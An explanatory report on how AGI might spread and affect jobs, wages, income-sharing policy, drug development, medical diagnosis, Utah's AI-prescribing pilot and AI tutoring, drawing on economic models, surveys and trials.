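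Software is the fairest test of the argument that AGI would spread quickly, because AI is strongest there, the work is already digital and few laws stand in the way. Brockman estimated that AI could do most of a programmer's tasks by the end of 2025. About half a year later, in May and June, roughly two in ten survey respondents said their organisations were using coding agents on a large scale, rising to 31% at the biggest companies. That is very fast compared with the spread of factory motors, but most organisations were still not using the agents on that scale.

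None of these numbers shows whether AGI has arrived. A business counts as an AI user whether it occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot or hands a whole department over to AI. Profit is also an imperfect measure, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers. The figures are a limited guide to how AGI would spread, because they describe products that people have to supervise. No model has yet met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, but one that did would remove much of the checking that now makes adoption expensive.

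AGI would probably reach people's phones within months of its release, because the apps and the customers are already there. Office-based services would probably take several years to change noticeably. Anything that depends on new laws, buildings or machines could take a decade or more.

### Rich and poor countries

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. The Census Bureau and Gallup figures cover only the United States. McKinsey surveyed people in 97 countries but weighted their answers by each country's share of the world economy, so the United States counts for far more than all of Africa.

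The first difference is access, since around two billion people, most of them in poorer countries, still don't use the internet and so can't use a chatbot directly. The second is cost. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI, and those costs aren't proportionally lower where wages are lower. If an agent costs $5 for an hour's worth of work, an employer saves $35 by using it where an employee costs $40 an hour, but spends $2 more where an employee costs $3.

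Companies in poor countries would therefore have less reason to replace staff with AI, but people there could have more to gain from its expertise. A farmer with no agronomist within a day's travel may have no other source of advice, so even an imperfect AI adviser could help. Poor countries may also have fewer old systems to replace, and replacing old systems was the main obstacle in the factories David and Wright studied. Many poor countries adopted mobile phones without first building a full landline network. They could do something similar with AI, but only in places with reliable electricity and affordable internet access.

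## What would AGI mean for jobs and incomes?

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. When AI takes over some of those tasks, the worker may end up better paid, worse paid or out of work. AGI is a harder case, because under most definitions it could do every mental task in the job.

### When AI does part of a job

Suppose a surveyor spends four hours inspecting a house and another four writing the report. She charges $400, or $50 an hour. Her town has 100 surveyors, who each do five surveys in a 40-hour week. Then AI starts writing the reports from the surveyors' notes at almost no cost. Each surveyor now has time for ten surveys a week, and inspection is the bottleneck, the step that limits how many surveys they can do.

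Pay depends partly on how many more surveys customers order when the fee falls. If it falls to $300 and they order 1,000 surveys a week instead of 500, all 100 surveyors keep their jobs and earn $75 an hour. If customers want only 500 surveys whatever the price, there is enough work for only 50 surveyors, and competition for it will push the fee down further.

The effect of partial automation on pay also depends on which task is left. Pay rises when few people can do that task and plenty of customers want it. If AI could judge the state of a house from a video and needed someone only to carry the camera from room to room, almost anyone could do that, and a surveyor's training would no longer earn her anything extra.

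### When AI does the whole job

Now suppose AI, with a robot if necessary, can do the entire survey for $2 of computing. Customers would have no reason to pay a person much more than $2 for the same survey. Loyalty or regulation may protect the old fee for a while, but eventually a surveyor who still needs eight hours would earn about 25 cents an hour. In the past she could have changed occupation, but that doesn't help if AI can do every other job as cheaply.

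This may not happen as soon as AGI arrives. Under the definition the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel, an AGI can cost up to five times as much as the people it matches. An employer would not replace a $40-an-hour employee with a system that costs $200 an hour. If the system's cost halved every year, it would match the employee's wage after about two years and four months, and fall to $2 an hour after about six years and eight months.

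The price of computing could also rise. If AI could do everybody's work, demand for computing would be enormous, and chip owners could charge far more than $2. Economists need a model of the whole economy to work out where wages would settle.

### Two models of wages under AGI

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into small tasks that take different amounts of computing to automate, and assume that machines can handle steadily more demanding ones. They also assume that extra output from one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another. In their model, automation pushes wages down by leaving fewer tasks that only people can do, but investment in machines pushes wages up by making those tasks more valuable, because the machines' output is of little use unless those tasks also get done.

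Their equations imply a simple test of which force is winning. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, L the number of workers and K the amount of capital, measured so that one unit does as much of an automated task as one worker. Labour stays scarce, and a worker earns more than a machine, as long as:

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

To keep wages above what a machine earns, the economy needs more than one machine per worker when machines can do half of all tasks, more than nine at 90% of tasks, and more than 99 at 99%. If automation goes from 90% to 99% before the economy can build 11 times as many machines, wages may fall to what a machine earns. Wages could therefore collapse before AGI arrives, while 1% of tasks still need people.

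Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of tasks in each period, but never all of them | Rise at about the pace of the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | Collapse sooner |
| Early burst | Many tasks soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover once investment catches up |

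Output grows up to ten times as fast in the AGI scenarios as under business as usual. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the same simulations, describes steady growth of 18% a year, enough to double the economy about every four years, while labour's share of income falls sharply. The scenarios' 5- and 20-year timelines for AGI come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the model shows what would follow if AGI arrived by those dates but is not evidence that it will.

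Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a less bleak conclusion about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do any work, including physical and social work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, which need not. In his model, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

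In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

A person earns as much as could be produced with the computing power needed to reproduce their work, because that is how much computing they save. Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), where H is the computing power needed to reproduce everything people do and Q is the economy's computing power. If the computers can do as much as the whole workforce, labour receives half of all income. If they can do 99 times as much, it receives 1%. Labour's share shrinks because the rest of the economy grows, so wages need not fall between those two points.

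Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would earn what they used to. In a competitive economy, workers would stay outside the zone only if they could earn at least as much as inside it, so AGI could not reduce total wages. This argument requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce resources. Workers in a real zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo accepts this but expects AGI to increase the supply of those resources too.

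Restrepo's result differs from Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because the two models start from different points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy in which computers do no work. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with a large stock of machines that can't run without them, and they lose that advantage when machines can do everything. Today's workers already have such machines, so Restrepo's result is less reassuring than it sounds. Many individuals could also lose a lot even if the total rises.

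How suddenly those losses come depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, Restrepo expects businesses to automate gradually and workers to move to other tasks as they do. If computing is plentiful and better software is the constraint, each advance can automate a task at once, and a worker's pay drops suddenly when AI can do every task they can. Neither model includes adoption delays like those that slowed electrification, which would give people more time to adjust.

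### What company leaders and economists expect

Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20%. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, expects the economy to create new jobs, as it did after the steam engine (Egan, 2025, *Why the Goldman Sachs CEO isn’t buying the AI jobs freakout*). American unemployment was 4% in November 2026. A rise to 20% would put about 28 million more people out of work.

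Mark Zuckerberg predicts more employment over time. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, he argues that computing power will always be limited, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If a company can use the same computing power either to design a product worth $100 or to do clerical work that an employee does for $30, it will design the product and keep the employee. But as computing power becomes more plentiful, companies will work through their best ideas. Once the next design is worth less than $30, the employee's job is at risk.

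Restrepo's model includes the same scarcity. It supports Zuckerberg's claim that people could still have work, but not the hope that their pay would keep up with the economy, because nobody in the model can earn more than the cost of the computing that would replace them.

Zuckerberg also expects people to invent new occupations, such as one-person studios that design custom toys, just as app developers appeared a generation ago. Korinek and Suh counter that new jobs combine old tasks in new ways. Writing instructions for AI, for example, involves deciding what you want, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. An AI that could do every existing task could therefore do a new job as soon as somebody invented it. Earlier machines could do only some of what people could, so the history of farming and factories doesn't refute their argument.

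Zuckerberg's forecast depends on which laboratories lead. He expects a much harder transition if they are the ones focused on automating office work. Those laboratories are Meta's competitors, so he has a commercial interest in saying this.

Economists expect smaller changes than either man. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and factory tasks. Even in that case, their median forecast for economic growth was 3.5% a year. They expected the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They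 attributed about half of the fall by 2050, equivalent to 10 million jobs, to AI.

The economists' rapid scenario is close to AGI, yet their growth forecast is about a fifth of the rate in the simulations. Many of the economists expected slow adoption, shortages of chips and power stations, and an ageing population. Korinek and Suh's main model includes none of these. Such obstacles make the economists' numbers plausible for 2030, but their figures for 2050 are harder to believe, because by then businesses would have had 20 years to adopt machines that could do nearly everything.

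The unemployment rate could leave out many of the people who lose work to AI. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the economists' median forecast for 2030 was 5% to 6% unemployment in every scenario, because people who retire early or give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. Amodei's figure could therefore prove too high even if AI eliminated a great many jobs.

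The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose AGI forecasts are among the more cautious, also disagrees with Amodei. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030.

Goldman Sachs's estimate falls between these. In October 2026 the bank estimated that AI could displace around 9% of American workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). The bank's Joseph Briggs points out that the economy already creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, the Miami Herald reports, and that creating them 5% faster would absorb everyone displaced. That would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade, but the argument assumes that the losses come evenly. Goldman warns that they could be concentrated in a recession, when businesses are keenest to cut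 costs. Its forecast also assumes that AI raises productivity by 15%, a large gain but far smaller than AGI would bring in either model.

### What has happened so far

Payroll records provide some of the most detailed evidence that AI is already affecting jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 million and 5 million American employees each month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment in the higher- and lower-ranked occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

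By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and base pay barely reflected it.

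The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work, as the task model predicts. Young workers may be more exposed because they rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI has also learned from, while experienced workers know things nobody has written down.

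AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but this evidence doesn't prove it, and nobody can yet say how much. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for differences in education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the difference between occupations also began before ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reports that the economist Torsten Slok blames a job market in which employers are neither hiring nor firing much. But a general hiring slowdown doesn't explain why the gap is largest where AI replaces tasks. The gap also remains after the researchers exclude technology companies and allow for higher interest rates.

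Similar evidence comes from France, where employment of people aged 15 to 29 in information technology fell by 7.4% in the year to the last quarter of 2025 while the industry's output kept growing, according to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*.

The wider labour market shows much less change. Clubic reports that Yale University's Budget Lab examined monthly American data since November 2022 and found no unusual shift in how quickly the mix of occupations was changing or how long people from exposed occupations stayed unemployed. The Lab's October 2026 update again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

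These findings are compatible with the payroll study, which found no widespread job losses either. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them reduces total employment by less than 0.4%. A change that small is easy to miss in national statistics, but the shortfall matters a great deal to someone leaving university.

Employers report small effects too. In December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) gives the results. In the past year, 11% of firms that use AI had cut staff, compared with 12% of firms that don't. Among the firms that use AI, 39% had added staff. Only 9% of the AI-using firms that made cuts said AI had played a major part. Where AI did play a part, employers were far more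 likely to say it had hurt inexperienced staff most than to say it had hurt experienced staff most.

In its latest count, from 1 December, Goldman found 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg compares this with the bank's estimate that data centres have lifted construction employment 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. The difference between the two numbers is not AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count leaves out people whom companies never hired, and the construction figure is an estimate of work that ends when the buildings are finished.

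The layoff count is also unreliable because it depends on the reasons employers choose to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Changes in AI's abilities don't explain these swings. Sam Altman has acknowledged that some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

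Goldman Sachs also estimated earlier in 2026 that AI was reducing American job growth by about 25,000 a month where it replaced people and adding 9,000 where it helped them, for a net loss of 16,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). It put the effect on the unemployment rate at 0.1 percentage points, but thought the true figure was probably smaller because its method missed some of the hiring for data centres. Some occupations have fared much worse, with employment in American call centres 39% below its earlier trend, according to Infobae.

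All this evidence is about AI that does part of a job. It shows that employers can respond by hiring fewer beginners long before they dismiss anyone, but it can't show what they would do with a system that needed no supervision.

### Which work might stay human?

Physical work in unpredictable places will probably outlast most office work. Korinek and Suh note that walking over uneven ground feels effortless to a person but takes a machine a lot of computation. An electrician in an old house has to squeeze behind walls, identify undocumented wiring and work safely around the family. Data centres have also increased demand for electricians.

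Even without better robots, an electrician's pay could fall if AI took over office work. Millions of former office workers would need jobs, and some would retrain as electricians. Getting trained and licensed would take them a few years, but the extra competition would eventually reduce pay.

A second group of jobs could survive because the law holds a person responsible for the work. For example, a court can punish the engineer who signed off a bridge if negligence causes it to fall. But checking work usually takes less time than doing it. If an engineer who used to complete two designs a week can check 20 made by AI, the same number of designs requires a tenth as many engineers. The number of jobs protected therefore depends on how thorough a check the law requires, which legislators can change.

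Some work has value because a person does it. Chess programs have been better than any human for many years, yet people still pay to watch grandmasters play each other. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep for people, such as that of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages rising even after machines can do everything.

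Restrepo doubts that the human touch is worth as much as people think. He asks whether parents would refuse much better treatment for a sick child because it came from an AI that lacked empathy. They probably wouldn't, but parents want a doctor to make the child well, and they may want something different from a priest, a singer or a friend. If customers specifically want a person, computing can't replace that person, and Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply. Pay in these jobs would depend on how much of their income people chose to spend on one another's company, care and talent. Nobody knows whether that spending would be enough to employ most of the workforce, but the economists in the survey expect care and service jobs to make up a growing share of employment in every scenario.

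### Ways of sharing the income

In both models, most income under AGI would go to the owners of computers and other capital. Wealth is already unequal, and in their rapid scenario the economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of it by 2050. Most proposals for sharing the gains involve paying people cash, giving the public a stake in the capital, or taxing it.

The simplest proposal is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The main objection is the cost. Paying $1,000 a month to every American aged 16 or over, about 276 million people, would cost $3.3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output. If AGI produced growth of 18% a year, the same payment would take only a twentieth of output after about four years. At the economists' 3.5% growth, reaching that share would take 20 years. A basic income large enough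 to replace wages would therefore be affordable only if AGI made the economy grow very quickly or the government raised taxes sharply.

Economists also worry that a basic income would lead people to stop working. Those in the survey thought it would lower the share of adults in the labour force by two percentage points, and they split almost evenly on the policy, with 37.4% in favour and 38.2% against. The worry is reasonable while the economy needs people's work, but it would matter much less under AGI, because output would fall very little if people stopped working.

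Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. A government could buy shares in AI companies and data centres through a fund and pay every citizen a dividend. Alaska has done something similar with its oil revenue since 1982. Unlike a fixed payment, the dividend would rise automatically if income shifted from wages to computing.

Public ownership is difficult because the public has to own the capital before it becomes valuable, or pay the full price for it afterwards. A government that had bought American chip shares at the start of October 2026 would have lost about a quarter of its money by the end of November. Public ownership could also give politicians control over a technology that Zuckerberg, among others, thinks no single institution should control. A fund that held shares without voting rights would reduce that danger, but would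 also give the public less say in what the companies do.

Taxes on capital or computing would raise money without the government having to own anything. The main objection is that they discourage the investment that produces the growth. In Restrepo's model, output grows only as fast as computing power, so anything that slows the building of data centres slows the whole economy. Companies could also build data centres in countries with lower taxes. In the survey, 45.9% of economists opposed a tax on computing.

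A tax meant to raise revenue would do little to protect jobs. A 10% tax would raise the price of the $2 survey to $2.20, which would not help a surveyor who charges $400. Raising the AI's price to $400 would take a tax of 19,900%, and customers would lose almost all the benefit of cheaper surveys. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers large gains, but that the economy loses a growing share of its potential output.

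The economists preferred retraining, which 71.8% supported. They thought it would bring an extra 2.76 million Americans into the labour force in the rapid scenario. Retraining makes sense while AI does only parts of jobs, because people can move to the tasks that remain. Under AGI, a surveyor could spend two years learning a new occupation and find that AI could already do that one too. Among the public, 57.1% supported guaranteed jobs, compared with 13.7% of the economists.

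All these policies work only if a government has something to tax or own. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to a system running in Virginia, and neither an American dividend nor basic income would pay her anything. The Philippines could tax local companies that use the system, but most of the profit would go to its owners abroad.

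## What would AGI change in health care and education?

People who lose income because of AGI could still gain a great deal from better medicine and teaching, and the companies promise both. Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, enough to prevent or cure most diseases. Zuckerberg says in his essay for Meta that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and that he now expects this "much sooner". He also promises everyone an agent that looks after their health around the clock.

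Before a cure reaches patients, scientists have to discover it, test it in people and get it approved, and someone has to pay for it. Medical advice from AI is already available on people's phones, so its effect depends on how good it is and what people do with it.

### From a molecule to a medicine

Drug developers usually start by choosing a target, such as a protein involved in the disease, and looking for a molecule that acts on it. They try the molecule in cells and animals before testing it in people. In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, measured how drugs fared once human testing began.

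| Stage | Purpose | Average time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Check safety and find a dose, usually in a few dozen people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs that the drug works, often in a few hundred people | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Measure benefits and harms, often in thousands of people | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Decide whether to approve the drug | 1.3 years | 91% |

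A successful drug took about ten and a half years from its first human trial to approval, and only about 8% of the drugs that entered human trials were approved. Discovery and animal tests add several years before that.

Phase 2 is the hardest stage because it is often the first real test of whether a drug's target matters to the disease in people. AI doesn't yet seem to help much there. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. Only four of ten had passed phase 2, and with so few drugs, that rate can't be distinguished from the industry average. AI may already be good at designing safe molecules but no better than people at choosing their targets.

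An AGI that understood disease better could help more drugs succeed in trials. If it doubled the success rate in phase 2 and nothing else changed, about 16% of drugs would reach patients instead of 8%. Each drug would still take about a decade to develop.

AI could also shorten some of the work around the trials by searching medical records for suitable volunteers, drafting applications to regulators and analysing results as they arrive. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. He has a point, because a trial of a drug with twice the effect, relative to the natural variation between patients, needs only a quarter as many patients.

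Large benefits don't make rare harms any easier to find. If a side effect affects a proportion p of patients, the chance of seeing at least one case among n of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, a trial of 300 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 people. Some questions also take years to answer, however many people volunteer. Finding out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years takes ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

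AGI might find better early signs of whether a drug works. Measuring the amount of virus in the blood, for example, greatly shortened trials of HIV drugs. But plausible signs can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths, until a trial showed that two of the drugs increased deaths. Researchers would likewise have to compare a computer simulation's predictions about the body with results in real patients before they could trust it.

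The Covid-19 vaccines show how much of the usual decade of development can be avoided. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it for emergency use that December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of those 11 months. They went that quickly because governments paid in advance, the company overlapped steps that normally follow one another, and the virus was spreading so fast that a trial of 30,000 people soon had enough infections to show whether the vaccine worked. Money and organisation could speed up other trials too, but for most diseases a trial would take longer to produce results. It therefore seems unlikely that most diseases will be curable within ten years of AGI, though it is plausible that many more good candidates will be in trials by then.

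Patients also need someone to pay for their treatment. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot to control spending, in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, will cover certain procedures. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a painful spinal condition, was refused a steroid injection three times and learned after the third refusal that AI had made the decision. The injection already existed and his doctor had recommended it, so AI that invents medicines would not have helped him.

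### Diagnosis in simulated and real cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* and announced it as *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play several members of a medical team, who discuss a case and decide what to ask next. An earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), used the same format, in which the AI or doctor starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name the disease.

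Microsoft's diagnostic AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The system's tests would have cost a third to a half as much as the doctors', according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

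Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9% of the hard cases right. Adding Microsoft's simulated team raised that by about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 a case, but brought no significant improvement in the emergency cases. The doctors worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team.

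In the simulation, the system questioned another AI program instead of a patient, and that program looked up the answers in the case record. A real patient may forget when the pain began, play down how much they drink or describe dizziness as "feeling funny". Doctors had also compiled the records, by examining people and deciding what was worth writing down.

The tests also included no healthy people, so they can't measure the harm done by false alarms. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in the 2025 version, which used only the journal's teaching cases, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs*. The emergency cases in the new study are more ordinary, but all of those patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and two have a dangerous cause. A system that catches 95%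 of dangerous cases and falsely flags 5% of the others would flag about 52 people, of whom 50 would be fine. Those 50 would face worry and unnecessary scans.

Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of people the hospital's emergency department had already treated. At several points between arrival and admission, the model matched and often outperformed doctors (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), an AI agent managed four simulated emergencies as they unfolded, using text, sound and medical images, and stabilised the patients. Microsoft and Beth Israel plan to let consenting patients talk to MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and to compare its recommendations with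 their doctors' decisions.

AI already diagnoses written cases better than a general physician working alone. AGI would very likely be better still, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about what happens before and after the diagnosis.

### When patients ask for themselves

OpenAI says about 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. The best test of how well such advice works is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults. Each read a description of a medical problem and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

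When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than the group without a model. Many left out important details, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered. Microsoft's simulation did not include this exchange between a person and a model.

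The models in the trial dated from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at asking follow-up questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, so they couldn't check how they felt when a model asked. The result is still a good reason not to predict how well patients will do from a model's diagnosis score. An AGI would have to be good at getting the facts from patients, because human doctors do this every day.

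AI has done better as an assistant to trained staff. In a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, run by the Kenyan company Penda Health with OpenAI, an AI system warned clinicians when they seemed to be making a mistake. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They found no significant difference in how many patients felt better afterwards. Many minor illnesses clear up anyway, so an improvement in care may be hard to detect from patients' recovery.

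### How Utah decides when to trust an AI prescriber

Utah offers an early example of how a government might let AI treat patients by itself. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and gels for mild to moderate acne. Patients photograph their faces and answer questions about their health. The app chooses from eight medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a visit to a dermatologist.

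Doctors' oversight shrinks in stages. They check every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy and doctors review them afterwards. After that, doctors check a sample of at least 10%. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app can move to the next stage only if it agrees with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", meaning a reason why a patient should not have the drug. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions, and says the company must notify the state of any harm within 24 hours.

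A hundred patients are too few to detect rare mistakes reliably. If ten of them had a hard stop, an app that missed one in five such cases would have about an 11% chance of catching all ten. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That helps, but the main protection is the choice of drugs, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A drug that can stop someone's heart would need much longer stages.

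Utah learned some of this from an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Physicians checked the first 250 renewals for each class of drug and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledges in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The state refused to suspend the pilot but dropped two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before starting, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

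Utah is now drafting permanent rules for its 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft distinguishes three kinds of system: those that only assist a clinician, those that act under an approved protocol before clinician review, and those that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. A company would be accountable for its system as a health-care provider is, and patients could still sue for malpractice.

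The pressure to extend this trust comes partly from a shortage of staff. KPCW reports in *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. But Utah permits one narrow use at a time, while an AGI could in principle practise every branch of medicine on the day of its release. States could run many pilots at once, but somebody would still have to define the limits and collect the evidence for each.

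Payment systems would have to change as well. American insurers usually pay doctors for each visit, but an AI system costs a lot to develop and very little each time it is used. Holland & Knight warn that paying for every use could lead to more consultations and higher bills without making anyone healthier.

### A tutor for every pupil

Zuckerberg promises everyone a tutor with "a PhD in every subject and unlimited patience", which would give all children help that only some parents can now buy. Private tutoring is one of the best-tested methods in education. A review of 96 randomised trials by Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020) found that it typically raised results by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 64th percentile of the class. If AI could do as well for a few dollars a month, the benefit would be very large.

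The evidence so far on whether AI helps students learn is mixed. In November 2026 *Education Week* reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Two randomised trials show that much depends on how the AI tutor is designed.

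*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school through four mathematics sessions. After the teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised with their notes alone, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints instead of answers. Then they all took an exam without help.

| Group | Practice score compared with notes alone | Exam score compared with notes alone |
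|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot evidently used it to get through the exercises and learned less as a result, though they didn't think they had. The better tutor's hints prevented this harm, but even that tutor produced no gain once the pupils had to work alone.

The second trial had a much better result. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, divided 194 physics students at Harvard into two groups. One studied a topic at home with an AI tutor while the other covered it in a well-run class, and they swapped for the next topic. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and typically spent 49 minutes on the lesson instead of 60. Their teachers had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor to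 work from, so it rarely relied on its own reasoning.

Harvard students are unusually good at making themselves study, and they took the tests soon after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show that an ordinary 13-year-old would benefit as much over a year. The Covid-19 school closures suggest how much this self-discipline matters. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) found that Dutch primary pupils made little or no progress during eight weeks of learning from home without a teacher or classmates in the room, even though lessons were available and nearly every household had broadband.

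AGI would certainly make a better tutor. It would make fewer mistakes and notice sooner why a pupil was confused, and if it could learn continually, it would remember what that pupil had found hard two years before. But it would also be much better at doing pupils' homework for them. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey worked as intended because the researchers controlled which version each pupil had, whereas at home pupils can easily open the ordinary version. Teachers could respond by moving more assessment into the classroom, where they can see who is doing the work.

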